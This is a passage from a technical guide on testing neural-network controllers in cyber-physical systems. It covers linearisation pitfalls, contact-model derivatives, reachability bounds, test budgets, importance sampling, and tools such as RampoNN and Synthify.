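[g₁, g₂] = (Dg₂) g₁ − (Dg₁) g₂

Since g₂ is constant, Dg₂ is zero. The derivative of g₁ with respect to θ is (−sin θ, cos θ, 0), so

[g₁, g₂] = (sin θ, −cos θ, 0)

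At θ = 0 this is (0, −1, 0), the sideways direction. Together with g₁ and g₂ it spans all three dimensions. If a system stays still when its inputs are zero, and its inputs can act in either direction, the Chow–Rashevskii theorem then guarantees that the inputs can move the state in every direction. If the system moves by itself, as the saturated cart does, brackets that span every dimension are not enough for this guarantee.

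A tester can also find the missing direction by linearising along a run where the robot is moving. With v = 1 and θ = 0, a small change in heading changes y' by the same amount, so A is no longer zero. Turning then affects θ directly and y through θ, and the rank is 3. A low rank at rest is therefore a poor reason, on its own, to discard a target.

This mistake matters particularly in a search for unusual behaviour. The states that the linear test wrongly excludes can be reached only by applying several inputs in a particular order. Random runs seldom produce that order, so they seldom reach these states either. A tester who filters targets with the linear test and checks the excluded ones with random runs would probably miss these states with both methods.

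### Contact and mode switches

A mode switch can make a derivative wrong even for tiny changes. Zhong, Han and Brikis (2022), in *Differentiable Physics Simulations with Contacts*, tested this with a ball that bounces once off the ground, without friction, gravity or loss of speed. If the ball starts 0.1 higher, it hits the ground later and has less time to rise, so it ends 0.1 lower. The derivative of its final height with respect to its starting height is therefore −1. The simulators returned these values:

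| Contact model | Derivative |
|---|---|
| Instant change of velocity, with the moment of impact located | −1.00 |
| Instant change of velocity, without locating it | 1.00 |
| Stiff spring, Warp | −1.57 |
| Stiff spring, Brax | 1.00 |
| Correction of position, Warp | 0.00 |
| Correction of position, Brax | −0.002 |

The wrong sign in the second row comes from omitting the timing effect that a saltation matrix includes, and a smaller time step does not correct it. The position-correction models return almost zero because they move the ball to the same height whenever it sinks into the ground, which erases the difference between neighbouring runs. These results are from 2022 versions of the tools.

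In another task, Zhong and colleagues calculated how the starting positions of two balls affect a score after one strikes the other. None of the simulators matched the exact derivatives, which are −0.399 for the first ball's horizontal position and −0.321 for the second's. One simulator that located the moment of impact gave −0.719 and 0. Both pairs add up to about −0.72, because the sum is the effect of moving both balls together, which only shifts the whole collision. A tester who checked the derivatives only by shifting the whole scene would therefore miss the errors in the individual values.

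Moving one ball sideways also changes the direction in which the two collide. *Improving Gradient Computation for Differentiable Physics Simulation with Contacts* (2023) proposes a correction that, according to Shu and colleagues, deals with changing contact directions.

Replacing hard contact with a spring makes the response smooth, but the derivatives are less reliable when the spring is realistically stiff. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* reports that errors in the derivatives grow with the stiffness of the spring, the speed of the collision and the time step. According to *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026), making contact stiff enough to be realistic also makes the gradient vary greatly across contact events. A softer spring reduces these problems, but the derivatives then describe an unrealistic collision.

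Even a correct derivative applies only while the order of events stays the same. A tester should record the mode sequence of each neighbouring run used as a check. If a neighbouring run's sequence differs from the original run's, the linear estimate does not cover the runs between the two.

### Long runs

Over a long run, small differences can grow until the linear estimate is useless. For the vehicle with x' = x − x³, the derivative of the final position with respect to the starting position, evaluated at zero, is e^T after T seconds. After ten seconds it is about 22,000, so the linear estimate puts a vehicle that started at x = 0.01 at x = 220, when it is actually at x = 1.0.

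According to the exact solution, the estimate is within 5% of the true position only if the starting point is within about 0.016 of zero for a three-second run, or 0.000015 for a ten-second run. In general, if neighbouring runs separate at a rate λ, the range of starting points for which the estimate is usable shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−λT), where T is the length of the run.

*Gradient Flossing* (2023) links this rate, the long-run Lyapunov exponent, to gradients in recurrent networks. Positive exponents make gradients grow exponentially along the corresponding directions, and negative ones make them vanish. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that gradients diverge in all common types of recurrent network if the state settles into chaotic motion. A controller with memory could therefore contribute to exploding gradients even if the plant is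 well behaved.

Averaging the gradient over many runs is of limited help when its variance is high. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) found that this variance grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps in several physics simulations. The standard error of an average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so if the gradient's standard deviation grows tenfold, a tester needs a hundred times as many runs to get the same standard error.

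Shu and colleagues measured this spread by launching their chain of masses many times with differences of about one part in a million. When the chain bounced repeatedly between two walls, the spread of the derivative grew about seventyfold between 40 and 1,300 steps. With one wall, the chain bounced once and the spread hardly changed.

Another experiment compared the same derivatives calculated in double and single precision. The cosine of the angle between the two results (1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles) was still close to 1 after 40 steps but fell to 0.79 after 80 and 0.48 after 320, while the score differed by at most about two parts in ten thousand. The size of the derivatives did not reveal the disagreement. With the states in double precision and only the derivatives in single, the cosine stayed above 0.999, so rounding errors in the states caused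 nearly all of the disagreement. A tester who runs a simulator in single precision on graphics processors should therefore repeat a few runs in double precision and note where the derivatives begin to disagree.

*Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) uses the timescale of a system's chaos to estimate how long a run can be before gradients explode. If the simulator can restart from a saved state, the tester can split a longer run into segments within that limit and linearise each separately.

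### Solvers that stop early

If a solver stops after a few passes, a derivative that assumes an exact solution can differ greatly from the derivative of the calculation that ran. Shu and colleagues compared the two by using each to adjust a chain's stiffness until its final shape matched a target. With four passes per time step, the two derivatives typically pointed about 52 degrees apart.

The effect on the search depended on which solver had produced the target. When it was the same four-pass solver, the search left 1.7% of the initial error with the exact derivative and 1.6% with the other. When it was a fully converged solver, the exact derivative left 0.2% and the other left 46%. A wrong direction can therefore be good enough to guide the search, but a tester can find out only by trying it with the solver settings used in the real tests.

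### Controllers that use cameras

Linearising a controller that uses a camera can omit the feedback from the camera. Suppose a camera measures the cart's position by counting dark pixels, each 0.01 wide, while another sensor measures its velocity exactly. In a simple renderer, each pixel is either dark or light. Moving the cart by much less than a pixel usually doesn't change the image, so the derivative of the image with respect to position is zero.

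Even if the network's Jacobian is accurate, the chain rule multiplies it by this zero, so near the origin the linearised cart responds to velocity but not to position. The sensitivity matrix predicts that two carts released 0.1 apart will still be 0.1 apart after three seconds, although the real controller brings them to within roughly 0.02 of each other.

Finite differences can also give misleading derivatives for the same image if the step is too small. If the tester moves the cart by 0.001, the pixel count stays the same nine times out of ten, and the estimated derivative of the measured position is 0. The tenth time, the count changes by one pixel and the estimate is 10. Moving the cart by 0.1, or ten pixels, gives the useful value, 1. The tester can detect the problem by repeating the calculation with several step sizes.

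A renderer that shades each pixel according to how much of it the cart covers would also give the useful value here. Computing that coverage is harder in a full scene, where objects hide one another. Dawson, Parashar and Fan had some success with differentiable rendering in *RADIUM*, but Shu and colleagues know of no systematic study of gradients that pass through both a physics simulator and a renderer. Until there is one, testers have little reason to skip a run because the camera derivative is small.

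### Checking a linear estimate with two runs

The most direct check is to simulate a run at the edge of the neighbourhood and compare it with the linear prediction. Repeating the comparison with half the change δ shows what kind of error it is. If S is correct and the system is smooth, the error shrinks roughly with the square of δ, so halving δ should divide it by about four.

For the vehicle with x' = x − x³, a start at 0.5 leads to 0.8433 after one second, and the derivative is 0.6494. Nearby starts give these results:

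| Start | Predicted position | True position | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.9732 | 0.9362 | 0.0370 |
| 0.60 | 0.9083 | 0.8978 | 0.0105 |
| 0.55 | 0.8758 | 0.8730 | 0.0028 |

The error falls by a factor of 3.5 and then 3.7, approaching 4 as the change gets smaller. Other patterns point to specific problems:

| Change in the error when δ halves | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Falls about fourfold | The derivative is right and the error comes from curvature |
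| Falls about twofold | The derivative is wrong, or the original run is at a kink |
| Hardly changes | The outcome jumps, or the simulator is noisy |

The bouncing ball shows the second pattern. If the simulator returns a derivative of 1 instead of −1, the error is 0.2 for a change of 0.1 and 0.1 for a change of 0.05. The tester should use changes large enough to exceed numerical error and should vary each input separately, because shifting all the inputs together can hide mistakes, as it does with the two balls. The tester should also check the direction with the largest singular value, since neighbouring runs separate fastest there.

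A fourfold fall in the error when the step is halved supports the derivative, but for a neighbourhood to be acceptable, the error at its edge must also be small enough. Neither test detects a narrow fault between the simulated points. For example, if the tester starts at x = 0.4 and checks the controller at 0.6 and then 0.5, a fault confined to a narrow band between these points adds no error at either check.

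### Sampling what was discarded

Testers should therefore simulate a random sample of the discarded cases. If 300 randomly chosen cases all pass, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the discarded set would fail. In a set of 100,000 cases, that still allows for nearly 1,000 failures. Sampling can therefore expose a pruning rule that is often wrong, but can't prove that the rule never discards a rare failure.

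It helps to sample separately from the cases that each rule removed. Rules based on low sensitivity, on a convex region of inputs with the same mode sequence, and on a Gramian energy limit can fail for different reasons, and one overall sample may include few cases from a rule that removed only a small number. If a sampled case contradicts the prediction, the tester should restore the other cases that the same estimate removed and examine why the estimate failed.

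When a linear test classifies a target as unreachable, it provides no input to simulate, so the tester needs another way to check the result. The tester can search for inputs that reach a random sample of these targets, using a method that does not rely on the same linearisation. For the wheeled robot, even a search over short sequences of "forward", "back", "left" and "right" would find the sideways manoeuvre.

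### Discrepancy bounds

Some calculations can justify discarding cases without relying on a sample. A discrepancy bound limits how far apart two runs can get, whatever their starting points within a chosen region. Let r be the distance between two runs that meet the same disturbance, and let μ be the largest eigenvalue of ½(A + Aᵀ) anywhere in a convex region that contains both runs. Then r' ≤ μr, so

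r(T) ≤ e^(μT) r(0)

For the cart, that eigenvalue is −s + √(s² + (1 − s)²/4), where s is the slope of the neuron. Its largest value is 0.5, when s = 0. After three seconds, two carts can therefore be at most e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as far apart as they started. This guarantees that a run represents, to within 0.1, any other run that starts within 0.022 of it.

This guarantee holds whether or not the carts are saturated, but it can be very loose. The true factor is at most 3.3 from p = 20 and 0.31 near the origin. Over 30 seconds, the bound allows the distance between the carts to grow by a factor of 3.3 million, although the real controller brings them together.

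The bound also depends on the network's steepest slope anywhere in the region, so it can't miss a narrow fault. If the cart's neuron had an extra peak with slopes of 500 and −500, μ would exceed 1,000 and the bound would be useless until the tester divided the region into smaller parts. Only the parts containing the peak would then have such a large μ. The calculation requires white-box access, or at least a trustworthy limit on the slopes.

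### Reachable sets for networks

Another approach is to calculate every output a network can give for a set of inputs. Tran, Xiang and Johnson describe exact methods for ReLU networks that divide the input set into pieces on which the network is linear. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of neurons, because each neuron can be active or inactive. Twenty neurons have about a million combinations, and a hundred have about 10³⁰.

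Approximate methods avoid this by calculating a larger set that is certain to contain every output. The simplest method passes an upper and a lower limit through each neuron. For the narrow fault with x between 0 and 1, the three ReLU terms have upper limits of 0.47, 0.46 and 0.45 and lower limits of zero. Combining them as if they varied independently gives a range from −460 to 460, although their combined value lies between 0 and 5.

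Dividing the input range into 100 cells narrows this to between −10 and 10. A method that also tracks which neurons are active does better. To the right of 0.55, all three neurons are active and their slopes cancel, so the method finds that the extra output is exactly zero. Only the two cells that contain the fault are left to examine. But with six inputs, dividing each range into 100 would make 10¹² cells, so practical tools have to choose carefully where to divide.

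Tran and colleagues also describe a simulation-based method. It calculates a "maximal sensitivity", a limit on how much the output can change within a cell, and uses it to set the size of a region around each simulated output. This limit applies to the whole cell, unlike a derivative at one point. The error accumulates from layer to layer, so deeper networks need more simulations.

By 2020, approximate methods could handle networks with up to 50,000 neurons, and one extension worked on image classifiers with tens to hundreds of millions of weights. Those figures are for networks alone. In a closed loop, the tester has to combine the network's output set with the motion of the plant and pass the result back to the network at every control step, so any overestimate in one step enlarges the set for the next.

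### Pruning with network bounds in RampoNN

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses such bounds to decide which simulations to skip. It tests control software with several branches, where a violation may depend on the order in which the program takes them. With k branches and H control steps, there are k^H possible sequences, or about a million for four branches and ten steps.

RampoNN works through these sequences as a tree:

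1. It analyses the program to find the range of commands that each branch can produce.
2. It uses a neural network that models the plant to bound the states that could follow a partial sequence of branches.
3. It passes these bounds through a second network, built from the requirement, to bound the robustness value. It widens the bounds to allow for errors in both networks.
4. If the lower bound is above zero, every continuation is safe and it discards that part of the tree. If the upper bound is below zero, every continuation violates the requirement.
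5. Otherwise it extends the sequence by one step, leaving out branches that the predicted states can't trigger. It gives complete sequences that are still uncertain to the falsification tool S-TaLiRo.

The networks use Bernstein polynomials instead of ReLU functions. On an interval, such a polynomial is a weighted average of its coefficients, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so its value always lies between the smallest and largest coefficient. For example, x(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1 has the coefficients 0, 0.5 and 0, which gives bounds of 0 and 0.5. The true maximum is 0.25, and writing the same polynomial with four coefficients lowers the upper bound to about 0.33.

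Tsujio and colleagues tried the method on a water tank and a car engine. They report that it found violations in up to 98.27% less time, or about 58 times as fast. On the engine with ten control steps, it was the only tool to find the violations deepest in the tree. S-TaLiRo on its own ran out of time after three hours. A version of RampoNN with ReLU networks also ran out of time, because its bounds were so loose that it classified almost every sequence as uncertain.

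The Bernstein bounds were much tighter than the ReLU bounds, but some were still loose. For the largest Bernstein model of the engine, Tsujio and colleagues state in the text that the calculated set was 19% larger than the sampled set. But the volumes in their table give 1,901% larger, or about 20 times the size. For a ReLU network with the same layers, the calculated set was about 18,700 times the size of the sampled one.

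RampoNN does not yet show how well this kind of pruning works with a learned controller. Both programs it tests are short and hand-written, and its neural network models the plant. A learned controller might have far too many activation patterns to treat each as a branch, so the tester would have to bound the controller's commands for whole sets of states.

The guarantee also depends on the limit on the plant model's error, which Tsujio and colleagues assume the tester already knows. If the tester estimates that limit from ordinary runs, it may be too small in the unusual states where a violation is most likely, and RampoNN could then discard a sequence that would cause a failure in the real plant.

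## Planning a test campaign and judging its results

A test campaign usually needs random runs to estimate how often the system fails and guided runs to find as many kinds of failure as possible. Both come from the same simulation budget, and a promising search can easily use up the runs meant for the estimate, so it helps to divide the budget before starting.

### The order of work

A campaign can follow these steps:

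1. Write down the allowed initial states and disturbances, with limits and a probability distribution for each.
2. Write down the requirements.
3. Choose a coverage measure, and note which differences between runs it ignores.
4. Run a random baseline, with no pruning.
5. Rank the inputs by their largest effect at any time in the run, and check the derivatives against a few extra runs.
6. Steer towards violations, and towards uncovered states that no sound bound has excluded.
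7. Simulate a random sample of the cases that each pruning rule discarded.
8. Show a person the runs that differ most from those already reviewed, including runs that passed.

At least one requirement should check that the system does its job, because a car that never moves would pass most safety tests. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of requirement "liveness", for example that a car reaches a minimum speed. It also uses four other kinds, which are hard safety limits, closeness to a reference value, reaching a steady state, and recovering from fluctuations.

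For the last step, the tester can pick one run from each new mode sequence, plus a few at random. If the reviewer objects to something that no requirement covers, the tester can write a new requirement and check every saved trajectory against it without rerunning any simulations. The tester can then use the random baseline to estimate how common the new problem is, provided that nobody chose the requirement by looking at the baseline.

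### Dividing 10,000 runs

The following budget is an illustration for a system with ten input values, and a real campaign may need a different split.

| Purpose | Runs |
|---|---|
| Random baseline | 2,000 |
| Ranking the inputs, with 20 Morris passes | 220 |
| Checking derivatives | 80 |
| Exploring for new behaviour | 2,500 |
| Steering towards violations | 3,500 |
| Sampling discarded cases, 300 for each of three pruning rules | 900 |
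| Replaying and explaining failures | 800 |

At a minute per run, this takes about a week on one machine. The time set aside for steered runs also has to cover computing the derivatives. If that doubles the time per run, as it did on Yaghoubi and Fainekos's steam condenser, the tester has time for only 1,750 steered runs, enough for 20 to 28 searches of the condenser's average length. Reviewing 200 runs at five minutes each adds about 17 hours of an engineer's time.

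The baseline should influence how the tester uses the remaining runs. If 20 of the 2,000 random runs fail in the same way, there is little point in steering towards that failure, and the remaining runs are better used for exploration and diagnosis. Exploration is also better than steering if the derivatives are close to zero almost everywhere.

However, the number of random runs should stay fixed. If the true failure rate is 0.15%, about one in twenty batches of 2,000 runs will contain no failures by chance. A tester who repairs nothing and keeps drawing new batches has a better than even chance of getting a failure-free one within 14 attempts.

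### What 2,000 clean runs show

If none of the 2,000 independent, randomly sampled runs fails, the approximation N ≈ 3/q lets the tester claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate q is below about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. One failure raises the limit to 0.24%, and two raise it to 0.31%.

This result is weaker than it may sound. If each run represents 30 seconds of driving, a failure rate of 0.15% means one failure every five and a half hours.

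The claim also applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. If the disturbance on the cart changes at random every tenth of a second, 2,000 runs without a failure are almost no evidence of how the controller handles a steady wind. The claim is limited, too, to one version of the controller, one simulator and the stated requirements. After the engineers repair a failure, the tester should rerun the old inputs to check the repair, but a new claim needs 2,000 new draws, because the engineers may have fitted the repair to the old ones.

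Steered runs do not support such a claim, however many of them pass. The search chooses each run using the results of earlier ones, instead of drawing it from the stated distribution. A gradient search can also get stuck and produce hundreds of nearly identical runs. If 3,500 steered runs find no violation, the tester knows that this search didn't find one, but can't calculate a failure rate from that. Runs from a coverage-guided search have the same limitation.

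### What importance sampling adds

Importance sampling can turn deliberately dangerous runs into an estimate of the failure rate. The tester draws the conditions y from a new distribution r(y), which favours dangerous conditions, instead of the stated distribution p(y). Each failing run then counts with a weight that corrects for this:

estimate = (1/N) × the sum of p(y)/r(y) over the failing runs

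Suppose a sensor error has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails when the error exceeds 4. The true failure rate is about 3.2 in 100,000, so 1,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no failure. If the tester moves the mean of the distribution to 4, about half the runs fail. A failure at exactly 4 has a weight of e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. With 1,000 runs from the shifted distribution, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 7% of its value. Ordinary random sampling would need about seven million runs to be as precise.

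Steering can show where to centre r, but the tester has to fix r after the search and then draw new, independent runs from it. The steered runs can't go into the estimate because nobody knows how likely the search was to produce them.

The method can also be badly wrong without warning. If the system in the example also fails when the error is below −4, the true failure rate doubles. A distribution centred on 4 would almost never produce such an error, so the estimate would miss half the failures and its calculated standard error would still be small. Drawing some runs from p helps detect failures that are fairly common under p, but not one this rare. The tester therefore needs to find a varied set of failures before choosing r, and should state that an importance-sampling estimate covers only the regions that r samples well.

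### Comparing search methods fairly

A tester choosing between search methods can compare their cost per failure:

(training runs + all search runs + derivative time, converted to runs) / number of distinct failures

The training runs belong in this sum because they can outnumber the search runs, as NExG's 440 training runs did. A tester who will reuse the trained model can reasonably divide the number of training runs by the expected number of searches.

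The sum should also include trials that reach the limit without finding a violation. Suppose method A has ten trials of up to 100 runs each. Two find a violation after 10 runs, and eight find nothing. Method B finds a violation after 50 runs in every trial. A uses 820 runs to find two violations, or 410 runs per violation, which is about eight times as many as B. Averaging only the successful trials would make A look five times faster than B.

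Most searches involve chance, so each method needs several trials with different random seeds. Ten are often too few. If one method succeeds in all ten trials and another in seven out of ten, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.21, so the difference could easily be luck.

Distinct failures are harder to count than violations, because two runs may violate the same requirement for different reasons, or different requirements for the same reason. A practical rule is to group violations by requirement and mode sequence, then merge or split the groups once their causes are known.

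### A search guided by a decision tree

Some recent methods don't use the system's Jacobian. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* uses a decision tree, which predicts the robustness value from a series of yes-or-no conditions on the inputs, such as whether the initial angle is below 4.18. The method runs random simulations, fits the tree to them and finds the branch with the lowest predicted robustness value. The conditions along that branch define a box of inputs. The method then simulates random inputs from the box and, if it finds too few violations, adds the new runs to its data and fits the tree again.

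The paper compares the tree with a neural network that imitates the whole system, on 37 requirements with ten trials each. The tree version found violations of 33 requirements and the network version found violations of 14, but the network version can't handle 13 of the 37. On the 24 that both support, the tree version found violations of 23 and the network version of 14. A requirement counted as violated if at least one trial found a violation, and on one transmission requirement the network version succeeded in only one trial.

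The reported times exclude the time spent training the network, which took between 6 minutes and 4.3 hours for each system. On one requirement for an oscillator, the network version took 0.5 seconds and the tree version took 7.6 seconds, including the time to build the tree. Training the oscillator's network took about 18 minutes, so the network would save time only after roughly 150 such searches. The paper's average times also exclude unsuccessful trials.

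The paper takes its figures for other tools from the report of a 2024 competition. The tree generally needed more simulations than those tools did. On one requirement for a line of five cars, it took 170 on average, while the quickest tool took 3. But it found violations of a fuel-control requirement in 21 simulations, and the comparison lists no success for any other tool on that requirement. That could be a real advantage or a difference in set-up. Finding out would require running all the tools on the same model with the same input limits.

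The tree is good at finding many violations. In tests of an aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system, it had found one violation after 400 simulations and 50 after 500. But these may be 50 examples of one failure, because the program searches inside the boxes that already looked dangerous.

### Replacing the network with a simpler controller

*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents Synthify, a tool that builds a short program, made of one or a few linear control laws, to imitate the neural network. Synthify searches for violations using this program as the controller, because it runs faster than the network, and then replays each violation with the real network. If the violation disappears, Synthify uses that input to correct the program. Unlike a Jacobian, which describes the network near one state, these linear laws have to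 imitate it across the whole range of tests.

Synthify also divides a combined requirement into parts and searches for a violation of one part at a time. It picks that part at random 90% of the time and otherwise picks the most promising one. This stops the search from repeatedly violating whichever part is easiest to violate.

Shi and colleagues compared it with PSY-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, on eight systems with neural-network controllers. Each tool had 50 trials per system, and the whole experiment ran ten times. In this table, coverage means the share of the parts of the requirement that the tool violated at least once:

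| System | PSY-TaLiRo: success | Synthify: success | PSY-TaLiRo: coverage | Synthify: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 99.8% | 100% | 50% | 98.6% |
| Pendulum | 0% | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Quadcopter | 99% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Self-driving car | 96.2% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Lane keeping | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Four-car platoon | 42% | 100% | 7.1% | 76.4% |
| Eight-car platoon | 0% | 100% | 0% | 81% |
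| Oscillator | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PSY-TaLiRo's success rate averages 54.5%, compared with 100% for the other tool. Shi and colleagues report the relative difference, an 83.5% higher success rate, which is equivalent to 45.5 percentage points. The tools were almost equally successful on four systems, but PSY-TaLiRo never succeeded on three others.

Success rate alone is a poor measure because it can be high when coverage is low. On the pole and the self-driving car, PSY-TaLiRo succeeded almost every time but violated only half the parts of the requirement. When Shi and colleagues had Synthify search for violations of the combined requirement, its success rate stayed at 100% but its average coverage fell from 83.9% to 46%.

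Synthify was reportedly 12.8 times as fast as PSY-TaLiRo at finding a violation, including the time it takes to build the program. This figure is a ratio of averages, and it is dominated by the four-car platoon, where Synthify was 129 times as fast. The median speedup over the five systems compared is 5.2. The other three systems are left out because PSY-TaLiRo found no violations in them, and this omission favors PSY-TaLiRo.

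A tester may not get the same results on other systems. Shi and colleagues started from 15 published systems and left out seven whose controllers had never violated a requirement, so every remaining system was known to fail. The speed gain also depends on the network being slow compared with the rest of the simulation. With Synthify, simulating the plant already took two-thirds of the time. If a detailed physics model takes most of the time from the start, a faster controller will save little. Synthify has been tried only on controllers with numerical inputs, not on ones that use camera images.

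### Do Jacobians find failures faster?

These results can't show whether a search that uses system Jacobians would do better or worse. Shi and colleagues discuss grey-box searches but didn't test any, because they wanted a method that works when the plant and controller are confidential. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* doesn't include Yaghoubi and Fainekos's method or NExG in its comparison either. The studies used different systems, limits and baselines, so ranking the methods by their reported gains would be misleading.

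The benchmark that Song and colleagues built would suit a direct test. It contains nine industrial systems, including a rocket landing, a chemical reactor and a wind turbine, in which they replaced the conventional controllers with neural networks trained by trial and error. One of the systems is the steam condenser from Yaghoubi and Fainekos's experiments, though with a different network. A fair test would give every method the same trained controller, description of the disturbance and computing time, including the time spent on linearisations.

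Song and colleagues first ran 100 random inputs on each system. Every system had at least one controller that never violated its hard safety requirement, but this shows only that such a controller's failure rate is below about 3%. They then applied two established tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo, to the controllers with no violations. They concluded that existing falsification methods, mostly designed for conventional controllers, were not effective enough for controllers with neural networks. Their experiment treated each system as a black box. The result is a reason to try other kinds of guidance, but it doesn't show that Jacobians would have helped, and it predates both Synthify and the decision-tree method.

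Until there is a direct comparison on similar systems, a tester can run a small one by giving each of two methods 500 of the 3,500 steering runs, over several seeds. This should reveal any large difference between them.

### Checking that a failure is real

When a run violates a requirement, the tester should first replay it with the same inputs and random seed. If the result changes, the simulator isn't deterministic, and the tester should replay the run perhaps 20 times and record how often it fails. The tester should also check that the inputs were within their limits and that the code for the requirement is correct. If every run violates a requirement at the start, as happened with two requirements in the Coverage Explorer experiments, the counterexamples are meaningless.

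The next check is whether the failure depends on the solver. Suppose the cart starts at rest at the origin, the disturbance is a constant 0.5 and the position must not exceed 0.6. With Euler's method and one-second steps, the simulated cart reaches 0.74 and violates the requirement. With half-second steps it reaches 0.57, and an accurate solution gives 0.55, so the violation comes entirely from the solver.

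In this test, the tester should change the solver's step size but not the controller's sampling rate. A real controller may overshoot because it reads its sensors only once a second, and making it read them more often could hide a genuine failure.

If the run involves contact, the tester should also vary the contact stiffness or repeat the run in a second simulator. A failure that appears in only one simulator may still be real, because the other simulator may be wrong. An engineer then has to decide which simulator is closer to the real system, if necessary by taking a physical measurement.

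### Finding the smallest deviation that causes it

A failure that occurs only under extreme conditions is usually less urgent than one that a slight change can cause. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) defines a problem called tolerance falsification. The tester describes possible differences between the simulator and the real world with a set of parameters δ, whose nominal value is δ₀. The controller tolerates a deviation δ if every trajectory under δ meets the requirement. The task is to find a δ, as close as possible to δ₀, that the controller doesn't tolerate.

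In one example, a small car has to drive between two boundaries without going too fast. One parameter multiplies its steering commands and another multiplies its speed commands, to represent inaccurate motors. The controller is safe at the nominal values, but at some other values the car swerves across a boundary.

Zhang and colleagues search in two layers. The lower layer takes one deviation and looks for a trajectory that violates the requirement. The upper layer uses the results to choose the next deviation, looking for small ones that still cause a violation. To help guide the search, it also measures how much the trajectories differ from those of the nominal system. Each deviation needs its own search, so the method can take many runs. Trying 20 deviations with 50 runs each would take 1,000 runs, more than the example budget's entire allowance for diagnosis.

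Starting from a known failure and moving it towards the nominal conditions takes fewer simulations. For example, if the cart's position must stay at or below 0.5 for ten seconds, a constant disturbance of 0.5 violates the requirement and a disturbance of zero does not. Repeatedly testing the midpoint between a passing and a failing value finds the threshold, about 0.46, to within 0.004 in seven runs. This method assumes that a larger disturbance is always worse. It also searches along only one line, so a smaller deviation in another direction may cause a failure.

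Derivatives can suggest that direction. If a passing run has robustness ρ, and the gradient of robustness with respect to the scaled inputs has length G, the smallest change that would cause a violation has a size of roughly ρ/G, in the direction that lowers robustness fastest. This is a linear estimate, so the tester has to simulate the changed inputs to check it.

### Finding the cause

The smallest deviation shows how little has to change, but a complicated scene may contain many objects that have nothing to do with the failure. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, look for the relevant objects in simulations where a car hits one of 10 to 14 obstacles on a track. They define an explanation of a crash as a set of obstacles that still produces the same crash when all the others are removed, provided that no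 smaller part of the set does so. The obstacles in the set stay in their original places. An explanation can include an obstacle that the car never touches, for example because the car swerved to avoid it.

Testing every subset of 10 obstacles would take 1,024 runs, and testing every subset of 14 would take 16,384. A search can avoid most of these runs by trying the most important obstacles first. An earlier method ranked each obstacle by the size of the smallest group containing it whose removal would prevent the crash. In one example, removing any one of five obstacles prevented the crash, so all five had the top score of 1, although only three belonged to the explanation.

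Yaacov and colleagues move the obstacles instead of only removing them. If d is the smallest change found that involves an obstacle and alters the outcome, the obstacle's score is

1 / (1 + d)

The five tied obstacles then scored 0.90, 0.66, 0.55, 0.38 and 0.36, and the top three were the ones in the explanation. Like a derivative, the score reflects how strongly a small change affects the outcome. But it comes from simulating finite changes, so it still works when the outcome jumps from a crash to a pass.

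The method works as follows:

1. It makes random changes to the positions of the obstacles, simulates the results and calculates the scores.
2. It starts with an empty track and adds obstacles in order of their scores until the original crash happens again.
3. It tests subsets of those obstacles to find a smaller set that still causes the crash.

In the example, computing the scores took 200 runs. Adding three obstacles and testing their subsets would take at most 11 more. Poor scores slow the search but can't make the explanation wrong, because the method confirms the explanation by simulation.

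Yaacov and colleagues tested this on two driving simulators with neural-network controllers, using 100 crashes for each of 15 types of track. When they used 50 or 100 runs to estimate the scores, the new ranking consistently led to an explanation in fewer runs than the old one, often far fewer. A crash can have several explanations, so they also measured how early each ranking placed the obstacles that appear in those explanations. The new ranking did better in 74 of 75 combinations of track type and number of obstacles, and tied in the other.

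The method assumes that the same scene always gives the same run. It identifies the obstacles that led to a crash, but not the fault in the controller. An engineer still has to find out whether the network misjudged a distance, for instance, or chose a path with no way out. The explanation makes that easier because it leaves a much simpler scene to study. It also helps engineers count distinct failures, since crashes with the same kind of explanation are probably the same failure.
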